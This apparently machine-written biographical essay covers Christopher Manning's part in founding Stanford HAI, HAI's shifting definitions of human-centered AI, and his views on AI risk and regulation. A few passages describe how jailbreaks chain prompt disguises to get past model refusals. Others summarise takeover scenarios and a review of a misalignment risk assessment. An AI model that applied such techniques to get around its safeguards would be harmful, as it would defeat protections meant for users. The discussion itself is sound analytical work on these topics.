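# Christopher Manning and the founding of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI

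## What part did Manning play in founding and running Stanford HAI?

Christopher Manning is an Australian linguist and computer scientist at Stanford University who works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. He earned his doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in 1994, then taught at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Sydney. In 1999 he returned to Stanford, where he founded the Stanford NLP Group. On his Stanford NLP Group home page, *Christopher Manning*, he dates his work on language with neural networks from 2010. That work earned him the IEEE John von Neumann Medal in 2024. From 2018 to 2025 he directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), which John McCarthy founded in 1963. Since October 2026 he has been one of three commissioners on South Australia's royal commission into AI.

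The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a university-wide institute for research, teaching and policy work on AI. It opened in March 2019 under two co-directors: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had run SAIL before Manning, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician who had been Stanford's provost. They use "human-centered AI" to mean AI that augments people, serves society's needs and is inspired by human intelligence. Manning was one of the institute's first associate directors, and HAI now counts him among its four founders. Documents from the founding years support both descriptions but contain very little about what he did.

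### The founding

Li and Etchemendy described the institute's origins in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), published the day before the formal launch. By their account, Li spoke to Etchemendy, who was about to become her neighbor, in her driveway in the summer of 2016. She told him that nearly everyone building AI came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that Stanford ought to bring the humanities and social thought into technology. In 2017 Li began discussing the future of AI with the university's new president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, and brought in two computer science professors, Manning and James Landay (who studies how people and computers interact), "to further develop the idea". When Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, Li asked him to co-direct the project, and the two of them then recruited four more professors: Russ Altman (bioengineering), Susan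 Athey (economics), Surya Ganguli (applied physics) and Rob Reich (political science).

Manning joined more than a year before the launch and before most of the leadership, but the idea already existed. Li and Etchemendy described his contribution only as developing it further.

Li and Etchemendy alone signed the public announcement of October 18, 2018, Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018). It set out the principles of human-centered AI and promised an institute to pursue them. Manning may well have helped shape those principles in the months of discussion beforehand, but his name does not appear in the text, and nobody has published an account of who drafted which parts.

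HAI formally opened on March 18, 2019 with a symposium where Bill Gates and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, spoke. In *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Adams reported that the institute had 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools, already funded about 55 research teams, and planned to hire at least 20 more faculty. Adams named Li and Etchemendy as its leaders and Manning as one of six associate directors, along with Altman, Athey, Ganguli, Landay and Reich. Adams also described HAI as the first initiative to come out of a long-range planning process that Stanford began in 2017 with an open call for ideas. This is consistent with the driveway story if Li and Etchemendy's plan was one of the proposals, which seems likely. The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019) credited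 the pair with conceiving HAI in 2016.

In 2019, then, published accounts credited two people with the idea, but later ones described a larger group of founders. In Stanford University's *Carlos Guestrin to lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), Guestrin, Manning's successor at SAIL, said that many of the core people who started HAI came from the lab, and gave Manning and Li as examples. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) named Li, Etchemendy, Manning and Landay as founders.

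That list matches the order of events in 2017, since Li approached Manning and Landay before the other four associate directors. "Co-founder" is therefore a fair title for Manning if it means an early member of the group that built the institute, not the person who came up with the idea. "Founding associate director" is also accurate as a description, because he held the post when HAI opened, but it does not seem to have been a formal title. Adams wrote "Associate Directors", and Manning's own biographies also leave out "founding".

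### His titles and what they involved

Stanford NLP Group's *Bios for Christopher Manning* collects the biographies Manning has supplied for talks, grants and web pages, and shows how he has described his role at HAI over time. His 2019 website biography lists the SAIL directorship but no HAI post, although Stanford had announced one for him that March. "Associate Director" first appears in 2020 and stays through 2024. In 2025, some biographies use "Associate Director" and others use "Senior Fellow", a faculty appointment at HAI that is separate from its leadership posts. The March 2026 version is the first to include "co-founder", and it no longer lists the associate directorship. His home page, which he last changed in June 2026, has the same wording.

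Manning's posts at SAIL and HAI overlapped for a time, so he did not simply move from one to the other in 2025. When Stanford HAI announced Guestrin's appointment to SAIL, it called Manning "HAI Associate Director and Senior Fellow." The byline of an article he co-wrote for HAI in October 2025 still listed him as an associate director.

Stanford HAI's website is inconsistent about whether Manning is still an associate director. In the November 2026 version of its *People of HAI* page, his entry reads "Associate Director and Senior Fellow", but he is missing from the separate list of twelve faculty associate directors further down. The same is true of Ganguli and the law professor Julian Nyarko. Someone may have updated one part of the page and forgotten the other. Manning himself had stopped using the title by March 2026, so the most likely explanation is that he left the post between October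 2025 and March 2026 and that his entry is out of date. HAI does not appear to have announced a departure.

Adams listed HAI's first six associate directors but did not describe their duties. The closest thing to a job description is in the merger announcement of May 2026, where Stanford HAI wrote that the statistician Emmanuel Candès would become an associate director "focused on computational resources". That suggests that associate directors may each look after an area. If Manning had one, the obvious guess is language and machine learning.

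Stanford HAI's profile of him, *Christopher Manning*, also links him to two HAI conferences. The first, in October 2020, was on combining neuroscience, psychology and AI. The second, in April 2022, was on accountable AI, foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and AI that acts in physical or virtual worlds. The profile does not make clear whether he organized them or only took part. He was also one of thirteen contributors to an HAI collection on generative AI.

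For almost six years, Manning ran SAIL while holding a leadership post at HAI. Guestrin estimated in 2025 that more than 40 of SAIL's core faculty had some involvement with HAI, either as active members or as recipients of its research money. Manning was therefore well placed to connect the older technical laboratory with the newer institute. No source credits him with a particular decision on hiring, grants or policy at HAI, and his title alone is not evidence that he made one.

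Landay started in 2019 on the same list of HAI associate directors as Manning, but went on to hold posts that Manning never held. Stanford University's *James A Landay* lists him as "co-founder and Vice-Director". By October 2025 he was a co-director with Li and Etchemendy, and he now runs the institute.

### Two publications for HAI

Manning wrote *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* with Etchemendy, Landay and Li, and Stanford HAI published it on October 30, 2025. It argues that companies are abandoning open science and that universities must take it over.

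They start with a change in corporate behavior. Ten years earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had come to NeurIPS, a leading academic machine learning conference, to announce Facebook's laboratory for fundamental AI research. By 2025, Meta was drastically cutting that laboratory. Google DeepMind had stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and was holding some papers back for six months. OpenAI preferred blog posts and product releases to peer-reviewed papers.

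The four argue that this matters because the field developed through open sharing. Researchers shared the back-propagation algorithm, the standard method for training neural networks, in the 1980s. University groups then pioneered deep learning, and public datasets and free software let others check and extend each result. Students learned from the same materials, and startups turned them into products. One example is Stanford CoreNLP, a free software toolkit whose development Manning has managed for years.

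Meta had reportedly offered top researchers packages of $100 million or more. In the article, the four interpret these offers as a "market failure of universities". They argue that universities have too little computing power and data, and too few software engineers, to train enough people to build large models. They propose "team science", in which university research centers on several continents would share data, computation, models and professional staff.

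The historical part of this case is strong, but it is less clear that the history applies today. Much of the openness the article celebrates dates from a time when a university group could afford to build a leading system, and the four concede that models have become expensive and that commercial pressure makes secrecy understandable. They do not say who would pay for the new centers. The salary figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because companies bidding for a handful of famous researchers might keep doing so however many students universities trained. And the article does not discuss misuse, the usual objection to giving powerful models away.

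Some of those difficulties come up in the second publication, *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 policy brief on China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) argued that American debate had fixated on one company, DeepSeek, when more than a dozen Chinese organizations were releasing powerful models openly. Manning is the last of the brief's five authors.

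The evidence on adoption came mostly from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of downloads there between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for models from American developers. In September 2025, 63% of new modified models on the site were based on a Chinese model. To compare quality, the brief used Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. In early December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

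Meinhardt and colleagues were careful with these numbers. Anyone can run a downloaded model privately, so nobody has a full count of use, and developers can tune their models to do well on leaderboards. The figures are good evidence that Chinese models were spreading fast in 2025, but weaker evidence of how much work people were doing with them.

One technical choice and one legal choice help explain the spread. American export controls had limited Chinese access to advanced chips, and many Chinese developers responded by using a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Developers had also moved to licenses that allow almost any use. The Chinese government encouraged open release, but the brief does not treat the result as a state project,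 since DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support.

In the brief, Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that cheap, capable models help countries and firms that cannot build their own, and reduce their reliance on American companies. But users who get an open-weight model through a Chinese cloud service may still depend on that provider and may expose data to it. Running the model on their own machines removes much of that risk. Chinese content rules can also shape a model's answers. Meinhardt and colleagues cited tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more susceptible than comparable American ones to jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They advised policymakers to study how people actually deploy these models before acting, and thought policymakers would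 probably need to deal directly with Chinese laboratories and regulators.

The two texts use "open" in different senses. The October article is about science in which data, code and methods are public. For most of the models in the brief, only the parameters are public, and the brief notes that full openness is uncommon. China's success with open-weight models therefore does not straightforwardly support the article's program. Both texts were written jointly, and nothing published shows which passages are Manning's, so they are better evidence of positions he was willing to sign than of views particular to him.

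### Reorganization and outside posts

Manning led SAIL until February 2025. In *Carlos Guestrin named as new Director of the Stanford AI Lab!*, Duong (2025) thanked him for leading it through a period of "enormous growth". SAIL became a center within HAI at the same time. Guestrin, the new director, described this as recognition of an existing collaboration and said the laboratory would keep directing its own research and teaching.

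On May 4, 2026, Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, a separate initiative with its own computing cluster, and kept the HAI name. Landay, HAI's director, became head of the combined institute. Li took a new post advising Stanford's president on AI, and Etchemendy stayed on as a senior fellow and adviser. In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI’s next era* (2026), Landay set out plans for research teams of 20 to 30 people, partnerships with universities abroad, and open code, data and models. These plans are close to the program that he, Manning and the two other directors had published six months earlier. Manning is mentioned as a founder but has no named role in the new structure.

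Manning also works as an investor outside the university. By 2022, well before the reorganization, he was an investment partner at the venture capital firm AIX Ventures, and one 2025 biography lists him as a general partner. In another biography from that year, he described the work as finding, choosing and mentoring young AI companies. The byline of the October 2025 article listed only his HAI post. Startups build on free models and code, so their investors have a commercial reason to favor openness, though Manning was managing free software before AIX appeared in any of his biographies.

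His connection with Moonlake AI, a startup that works on world models (AI models of how an environment behaves), is less clear. According to *Moonlake AI* on the funding database raising.fi, AIX Ventures led the company's $28 million seed round in October 2025. Manning appeared with Moonlake's Fan-yun Sun on the podcast Latent Space, where Sun said they met through a co-founder, Sharon, who had worked with Manning. Sun did not give Manning's title in that exchange, and Manning's home page biography of June 2026 does not mention either company.

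## What does HAI mean by "human-centered AI", and what did Manning write of it?

HAI has defined human-centered AI several times since 2018. Most of these definitions have the same three parts, but their wording differs significantly. Manning wrote one under his own name, so it is the best evidence of how he understood the term.

### The 2018 announcement

In Stanford HAI's October 2018 announcement, Li and Etchemendy based human-centered AI on three ideas. AI should incorporate more of the "versatility, nuance, and depth of the human intellect" so that it serves people better. Researchers should keep studying AI's effect on society, and their findings should guide its development. AI's ultimate purpose should be to enhance humanity, not diminish or replace it.

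These ideas do not depend on one another. A company could, for example, build AI with very humanlike abilities in order to replace its staff.

Li and Etchemendy also worried that automation was making millions of people's jobs insecure, that AI-generated content was making it harder to tell fact from fiction, and that machine learning could easily amplify prejudice and inequality, as biased systems had shown. They did not list human extinction among these harms. They compared AI with nuclear energy and biotechnology, which can also help or harm, but only to point out that AI development is global and has a low barrier to entry. "We can't control something so diffuse," they wrote, though people could still guide it. They meant control over who builds and uses AI, not over a system that acts against its makers' wishes. The omission of extinction is good evidence of their priorities, but only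 weak evidence of what they thought about the risk, since a launch announcement need not cover every danger.

By the launch in March 2019, they had fitted the ideas to the institute's initials: human impact, augmentation and intelligence. In that version, which Stanford HAI also published, they replaced "enhance our humanity" with the more practical aim of augmenting human capabilities. They made the goal for intelligence more ambitious, writing that AI researchers must develop intelligence "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence". They added privacy violations and poorly tested products to the harms, but again did not mention extinction.

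### Manning's definitions

Manning wrote Stanford HAI's one-page *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* in September 2020. It explains basic terms such as machine learning and deep learning, and ends with human-centered AI, which he defined as AI that seeks to augment people's abilities, address their societal needs and draw inspiration from them. He added that it produces "effective partners and tools for people", and gave the example of a robot that assists older people and keeps them company.

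Manning left out the half of HAI's augmentation principle that says AI should avoid replacing people. In his own example, a robot helps an older woman cook and dress. This extends what she can do, but it may also replace a paid carer, which could be an objection under HAI's 2019 wording but not under Manning's. The most likely reason for the omission is that he had only a page.

Manning's clause on societal needs also differs from what Li and Etchemendy wrote. They wanted researchers to study and forecast AI's impact, whereas he made meeting society's needs part of AI's purpose. His version sets a higher standard for AI, which must aim to be useful, but it drops the duty to look for harm. He did not explain who decides which needs count.

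Drawing inspiration from human beings is a looser requirement than matching their intelligence. Elsewhere on the page, Manning described the networks used in deep learning as "a little like" the layered neurons of the brain. If that resemblance counts, most modern AI draws some inspiration from people.

Manning revised the *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* in April 2022 but did not change the entry on human-centered AI. He added the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and foundation models, with GPT-3 as an example. He also changed one word in his entry on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. Both versions describe AGI as the pursuit of "broadly intelligent, context-aware machines", in contrast to narrow AI for tasks such as face recognition. In 2020 he wrote that "effective social chatbots or human-robot interaction" would need AGI, and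 in 2022 he replaced "social" with "adaptable".

Neither version mentions any danger from AGI, but the page does not discuss the dangers of narrow AI either, so the omission is little evidence of Manning's views on risk. Read together, the entries connect AGI to human-centered AI. If good human-robot interaction needs AGI, then so does a good robot companion, his one example of human-centered AI. Manning evidently did not see human-centered AI as an alternative to building general intelligence.

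Both one-page versions name Manning as the author. The web copy, Stanford HAI's *Brief Definitions of Key Terms in AI* (2022), has the same wording but names only the institute, which means HAI adopted his definition as its own.

### HAI's wording in 2026

Stanford HAI now sums up its mission on its *About* page with the same three initials. It says AI should be guided by human impact, designed to augment people rather than replace them, and inspired by human intelligence. "Inspired by" is closer to Manning's wording than to the 2019 goal of matching human subtlety. Landay, HAI's director, adds that augmentation should enhance "our empathy, creativity, judgment, and wisdom".

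Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines human-centered AI differently, as an approach that prioritizes human needs, values and well-being. HAI's longer entry, *What is Human-Centered AI?*, adds collaboration between humans and machines, but neither entry mentions augmentation or inspiration from human intelligence. The glossary also defines AGI as having human-level ability "or beyond", a possibility Manning's entry did not mention.

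### Applying the definition to a coding agent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful test case because its AI now writes most of its code. According to The Decoder, Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code in the company's products by mid-2026, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. One employee had not written any code for about five months. In October, the French technology site LeMagIT put the share at 90% in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), citing the company's stock market filing.

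There is good evidence that such an agent augments the people who use it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. An accountant who can now build working software has gained an ability, but the same result gives employers a reason to hire fewer programmers.

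Whether the agent replaces people depends on the employer. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's Krishna Rao said the company had hired many more people as Claude made them more productive. The article contrasted this with tens of thousands of layoffs at Block, Meta, Amazon and other companies. Under HAI's 2026 wording, a company that buys a coding agent in order to dismiss its programmers is clearly replacing people, and one that keeps everyone and gets more done is clearly augmenting them. Many companies will fall in between. They will have the agent write the code, keep most of their programmers and hire fewer beginners. HAI's wording does not make clear whether replacing a task, or a job that someone would otherwise have had, counts as replacing people. All these cases would probably fit Manning's version, since somebody's abilities grow in each.

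The societal-needs clause can't be used to judge the agent itself, because the same agent could write hospital scheduling software or a gambling app. HAI's principle about human impact is easier to check, by finding out whether the company studied the effects on its staff and customers and whether it changed anything as a result.

The agent easily meets the requirement of inspiration from human intelligence, because it is a neural network that learned from human writing and code, but almost any rival product would meet it too. The requirement can even work against augmentation, since the more closely an agent matches a skilled programmer, the better it can replace one.

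### Criticisms of the term and the institute

Some scholars think "human-centered AI" is too vague to be very useful. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) treats it as an umbrella term and lists several competing definitions, including one from Landay. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, goes further and argues that AI is necessarily human-centered. For Guest, AI is any relationship in which a machine seems to take over some human mental work, so even an abacus can qualify. Because people are always part of that relationship, the label does not distinguish one kind of AI from another.

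That conclusion depends heavily on Guest's very broad definition of AI. Someone who uses "human-centered" to describe a design priority can accept that people are always involved and still think some designs serve them badly. Guest's proposed replacement is more useful. It separates technology that enhances a skill, technology that harmlessly replaces some mental work, and technology that displaces a skill so that people lose it or never learn it. A calculator saves time for an adult who can add, but may stop a child from learning how. For the Anthropic employee, the important question would be whether five months without writing code had weakened their ability to judge code.

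Landay has offered something like a reply to the charge of vagueness. At a conference covered in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022), he proposed that designers consider users, the wider community and society from the start. A self-driving car, for example, has to work for its passengers and for cyclists nearby. Landay also cited a Texas study predicting that such cars would worsen congestion as people moved farther from work, and asked whether the money should go to public transportation instead. At the same conference, Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon described a casino that replaced its bartenders with machines, after which the cocktail servers complained of slow service, poor drinks and lower tips. Designers using Landay's method would notice effects like these, and could conclude that nobody should build the system. The method does not explain how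 to weigh a gain for users against a loss for everyone else.

A second criticism concerned the people HAI chose. The institute had declared that "the creators and designers of AI must be broadly representative of humanity". In March 2019, Quartz reported in *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* that more than 100 of the 121 faculty first announced appeared to be white, and that most were men. Gizmodo counted 72 white men among 114 people in *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’*. Cybersecurity executive Chad Loder had noticed that the list included no Black faculty. After Gizmodo asked about this, HAI added Juliana Bidadanure, a philosopher who had spoken at the launch.

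Judging race by appearance is imprecise, but HAI did not dispute the overall picture. It told Gizmodo "we're not where we should be" and pointed to its plan to hire 20 more faculty. A spokesperson told Quartz that the problem would take years to fix and that women made up 30% of HAI's leadership. The criticism exposes a gap in the definition, though it does not refute it. If AI is to serve society's needs, somebody has to identify those needs, and in 2019 a fairly narrow group was in charge of that.

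HAI's funding raises a similar problem, because companies that profit from automation help pay for research into its effects. Research Live's *Stanford University launches AI institute* reported that the institute's first advisory council included Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Jeff Dean of Google. Stanford HAI (2021) named Amazon Web Services and IBM as founding corporate members. In a column for Stanford Politics (2020), the student Matthew Frank argued that such ties undermined HAI's credibility as a critic of the industry, and objected that the funding amounts were secret. However, his example of possible influence came from Oxford, and he did not identify any HAI research that a donor had changed.

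Etchemendy had already written in Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019) that HAI sought money from five kinds of source to avoid depending on any one, and that no outside body set its research agenda. HAI would fund applications of AI only if they aimed "directly or indirectly" at human well-being.

The claim about the research agenda is hard to reconcile with what HAI later offered companies. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 brochure *HAI Founding Members Program*, a $5 million annual membership includes a yearly fund of $1,155,000, which members can spend on research and other activities at Stanford that match their own AI priorities. The fund is only about 23% of the fee, and faculty may still report whatever they find, but these companies do influence which questions researchers study. In its 2025 annual report, Stanford HAI counted more than 50 new projects funded through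 its industry program. The most likely harm is that researchers will neglect questions no sponsor wants to pay for, which would be difficult to detect from published work.

### Shneiderman's alternative

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defines human-centered AI mainly in terms of human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, measures automation and human control separately, whereas engineers have often assumed that more automation means less control. He argues that designers of complex systems should usually aim for a high level of both. A digital camera, for instance, automates a great deal, but the photographer still chooses the picture.

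He allows exceptions for airbags, which have to act before anyone could approve it, and for playing the piano, which people want to do themselves. He warns mainly against excessive automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers left an automated flight control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

Shneiderman shares HAI's preference for enhancing people over replacing them, and he spoke at its 2022 conference. But Manning wrote of "partners and tools", while Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or partners. They also differ over robots for older people. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman argued that a home robot that clears the dinner table would erode its owner's agency. He would rather build a small dishwasher beside the table, or use AI to match older people with volunteers who deliver meals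 and stay to talk. The dishwasher may suit someone who can still load it, but a person with severe disabilities might gain more independence from the robot.

Shneiderman's approach leads to more specific questions about the coding agent than HAI's does. Can the engineers predict what the agent will do, stop it, and trace a failure through its logs? With eight times as much code to check, they may start approving changes they have not read, which would leave them with little real control. His test is less help to the programmers who lost their jobs, because the remaining engineers could still have full control of the agent.

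## What has Manning said about existential risk and regulation?

Manning has discussed the dangers of AI in talks and interviews since at least 2019, though he did not mention them in his definition of human-centered AI. He doubts that AI will take over the world and worries more about who will own it, what powerful people will do with it and what will happen to everyone else's jobs. He has called for regulation but has said little about what it should contain.

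### The Singapore talk

Manning gave his fullest known account of AI risk at a workshop on large model safety in Singapore on April 23, 2025. Stanford Linguistics's *Manning in Singapore* (2025) lists the talk's title as "Large Model Safety: The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear". No slides or video seem to be public, and his own list, *A few talks by Christopher Manning*, doesn't include the talk. The details come from one attendee's published notes, which paraphrase Manning, so the wording and perhaps some of the emphasis are the attendee's.

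Manning's example of careless building was a speech at a Paris summit in February 2025, in which US vice president JD Vance promised that the government would not hinder AI innovation. For paralyzing fear, he cited "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, humanity could lose control of AI by the end of 2027, robots rapidly take over industry, and a bioweapon finally wipes people out. Manning thought both extremes were wrong and sorted the risks between them into three classes.

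The first class covers harms that developers can reduce by working on the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks easily get around the refusals. Companies patch the attacks they know about, so attackers find new ways to disguise a request, such as rewording it or encoding the text, and then combine them. With 20 disguises, an attacker who applies five in a row has 3.2 million sequences to choose from. Manning concluded that models may never be fully safe in this sense. He thought this mattered little as long as ordinary users rarely saw harmful output, and that most of the work of controlling harm should happen downstream of the model.

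That standard is reasonable for offensive text. It is much less reassuring for weapons, where the concern is a determined attacker who may need to succeed only once.

Manning put false answers in the same category. People tend to believe a model that sounds confident, and training on human preferences can make the problem worse, because people often prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is true. He cited Tian and colleagues (2023), who cut the rate of invented facts by more than half by rewarding factual accuracy. He also described work by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) on "self-destructing" models, which are easy to adapt to their intended tasks but hard to adapt to harmful ones.

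The second class is social instability. Manning thought AI researchers should be very concerned about it and that they discussed it least. His argument was economic:

1. AI models have become much better at general question answering, while the cost of running them has fallen sharply.
2. Lower prices lead companies to use more AI, including for work that people used to do. Those people need time to find other jobs, so unemployment rises.
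3. Because AI can do the work of other inputs to production, including labor, the owners of capital earn a higher return.
4. When the return on capital (*r*) exceeds the growth rate of the economy (*g*), wealth concentrates among people who already have it. Manning took this step from the economist Thomas Piketty.
5. Inequality and lost jobs lead to unrest, populist uprisings and violence. In the longer run, new opportunities from the technology spread more widely.

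The fourth step depends on the gap between the return on wealth (*r*) and economic growth (*g*), and AI could raise both. If a fortune earns 5% a year, its owners reinvest everything, and the economy grows by 2%, the fortune doubles relative to the economy in about 24 years. If AI raises the return to 8% and growth stays at 2%, doubling takes about 12 years. But if growth also rises to 5%, doubling takes about 25 years, so AI barely changes how fast wealth concentrates. Manning's conclusion therefore depends on AI benefiting owners more than the economy as a whole. That is plausible if AI mostly replaces workers, but less so if it mostly helps them. Taxes and wider share ownership could also weaken the effect. The last step, from inequality to violence, is a political prediction, and the notes contain no separate argument for it.

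Manning put "AI 2027" in the third class, "science fiction" or existential risk. He thought such forecasts repeated familiar science fiction plots and exaggerated what AI could do. He expected no singularity in this decade or the next, and thought one might never happen. If one did, he thought it would unfold gradually over decades. He also criticized people such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun for underestimating language models. In his view, Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg overestimated them by treating benchmark scores as effects on society.

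A risk's resemblance to fiction is a weak argument against it, since novelists described trips to the moon long before engineers made one possible. Gradual change can also be unsafe. Manning's own worry about jobs and wealth concerns gradual change, and people could also hand over control of important decisions a little at a time.

### Earlier statements on extinction and the singularity

In January 2023, when the University of Amsterdam gave Manning an honorary doctorate, the university's newspaper, Folia, asked him about Elon Musk's claim that AI is the greatest existential threat to humanity. "I'm not convinced of that," he replied, as van den Beukel (2023) reported in *Honorary doctor Chris Manning*. He said of the idea that AI might take over the planet, "I see no reason why this would happen." He thought the obsession with superintelligent AI drew energy away from society's existing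 problems. He also remarked that the prominent people raising the alarm were all white men.

That last remark is about the speakers, not whether they were right. The point about wasted energy works only if the risk is small or nobody can do anything useful about it yet. So his case depends mostly on there being no reason to expect a takeover. People who disagree with him argue that there is one, because a capable system pursuing almost any goal would do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke about the catastrophic risks of superintelligent agents at the same Singapore workshop. Neither the Folia interview nor the notes from Singapore include a reply from Manning to this argument.

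Manning has these doubts even though he expects a lot from the technology. He told Folia that computers would eventually understand language fully, although he was unsure whether they could understand happiness or despair without emotions like ours.

Manning had also raised the subject in public lectures. In slides for a 2019 engineering symposium, *Riding the AI Wave*, he asked whether people should fear an imminent singularity, whether everyone would lose their jobs, and whether almost all the money would go to "5–10 enormous technology giants". He advised his audience to fear what powerful people would do with AI, and "the decline of human intelligence" more than the rise of artificial intelligence. The same slides presented HAI's three principles.

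He asked these questions again five years later in *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy* (2024), the last lecture of his Stanford course on language processing, and added the question of whether a singularity would "threaten human survival". He had also changed his definition of a singularity, from machines with AGI in 2019 to machines with AGI beyond the human level in 2024. The stricter definition describes a more distant event, which may partly explain his later confidence that no singularity is near.

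The 2024 slides contain no written answer to the survival question, but they include a page of criticism apparently borrowed from the annual State of AI Report. On that page, the software developer François Chollet says that no existing AI technique could cause extinction, and the researcher Timnit Gebru argues that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms such as bias and worker exploitation. Manning's choice of the page fits what he told Folia but does not show that he agreed with every critic on it. He then returned to his usual theme, telling students to worry about what "people and organizations with power" would do with AI.

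Manning also doubted that AGI would arrive soon. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Chris Manning*, a second-hand summary of Manning's interviews, he told a Stanford audience in 2023 that it was "irrational exuberance" to be sure that AI would outdo humans at nearly everything by 2030. He left open how far AI might get in the long run.

### His forecasts and the evidence from 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", has become more confident since Manning criticized its scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of this before 2029. The authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

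This bears on Manning's claims that forecasts for 2030 were exuberant and that no singularity would come in this decade or the next. The usual route to a singularity is AI that can do AI research, because each system could help build a better one. The update is only a forecast, from the group he was criticizing, so it cannot prove him wrong. But the group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is an early sign one would expect if he were wrong. The estimate does not settle whether the change would be abrupt, since slow experiments or a shortage of chips could hold research back.

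Even so, Manning's confidence about the next decade now looks hard to defend. In May 2023, he called ChatGPT "a shocking surprise" on *The future of computational linguistics*, an episode of a Stanford Engineering podcast hosted by Russ Altman, another of HAI's first associate directors. He explained that until about 2017 researchers had thought of language models as tools for small jobs such as predicting nearby words, and that nobody expected making them much bigger to lead to language understanding. Researchers who missed a change of that size a few years ahead are in a poor position to rule one out for 15 years.

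The evidence on whether AI might escape human control is more favorable to him, at least for now. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, assessed this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

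Like Manning, METR judges that takeover is not a present danger. Its judgment gives much less support to his stronger statement that he saw no reason why a takeover would ever happen. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it could grow as they improve, and the AI Futures Project expects them to improve very soon.

Manning's concerns about jobs have held up better, although the damage so far is narrower than he feared. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits the second step of his argument, in which AI takes over work and people need time to find something else. But they did not find displacement across the whole workforce, and their result does not show whether AI is concentrating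 wealth or whether unrest will follow.

Manning was too cautious about programming. According to the Singapore notes, he thought the claim that AI would replace most programmers was partly valid. He cited a 26% gain in speed for junior developers and only marginal gains for senior ones. The gains at Anthropic, where daily code rose eightfold, are clearly not confined to beginners, although that figure is a crude measure of useful work and the company is an unusually keen user of its own product. The employment figures also suggest that employers can want fewer junior workers even when a tool helps those workers most.

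### Regulation

Manning's clearest statement on regulation comes from the same 2023 podcast. When Altman asked about the main risks of language models, Manning began with persuasion. Companies and political campaigns have long paid people to write text to influence others. Models could do this about a hundred times more cheaply and, he thought, much better, because developers could tune a model to a single person. He imagined one especially good at telling Altman how to vote. He also worried about disinformation from governments and large companies.

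His other concern was bias. Powerful people write much of the text that models learn from, so models represent other people less well. If nearly everyone uses the same few models, they all encounter the same biases, and the people those biases disadvantage have few alternatives.

Altman then asked whether society had begun to decide what to allow. Manning replied that the discussion was not as fast or focused as it needed to be. He told Stanford Engineering there was "no doubt" that people should do more to consider the consequences and "regulate what kinds of things are and aren't okay". He added that most members of Congress barely understood current social media, let alone language models.

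Manning's remark about Congress was a complaint that legislators were moving too slowly, though out of context it could be read as a reason to wait until they know more. He did not call regulation premature there or in the Folia interview. According to the notes, he did not do so in Singapore either, where he used Vance's hands-off speech as an example of carelessness. He has come closest to recommending delay in *Beyond DeepSeek*, the jointly written brief, which advises studying how people use Chinese models before acting, but that advice covers only those models.

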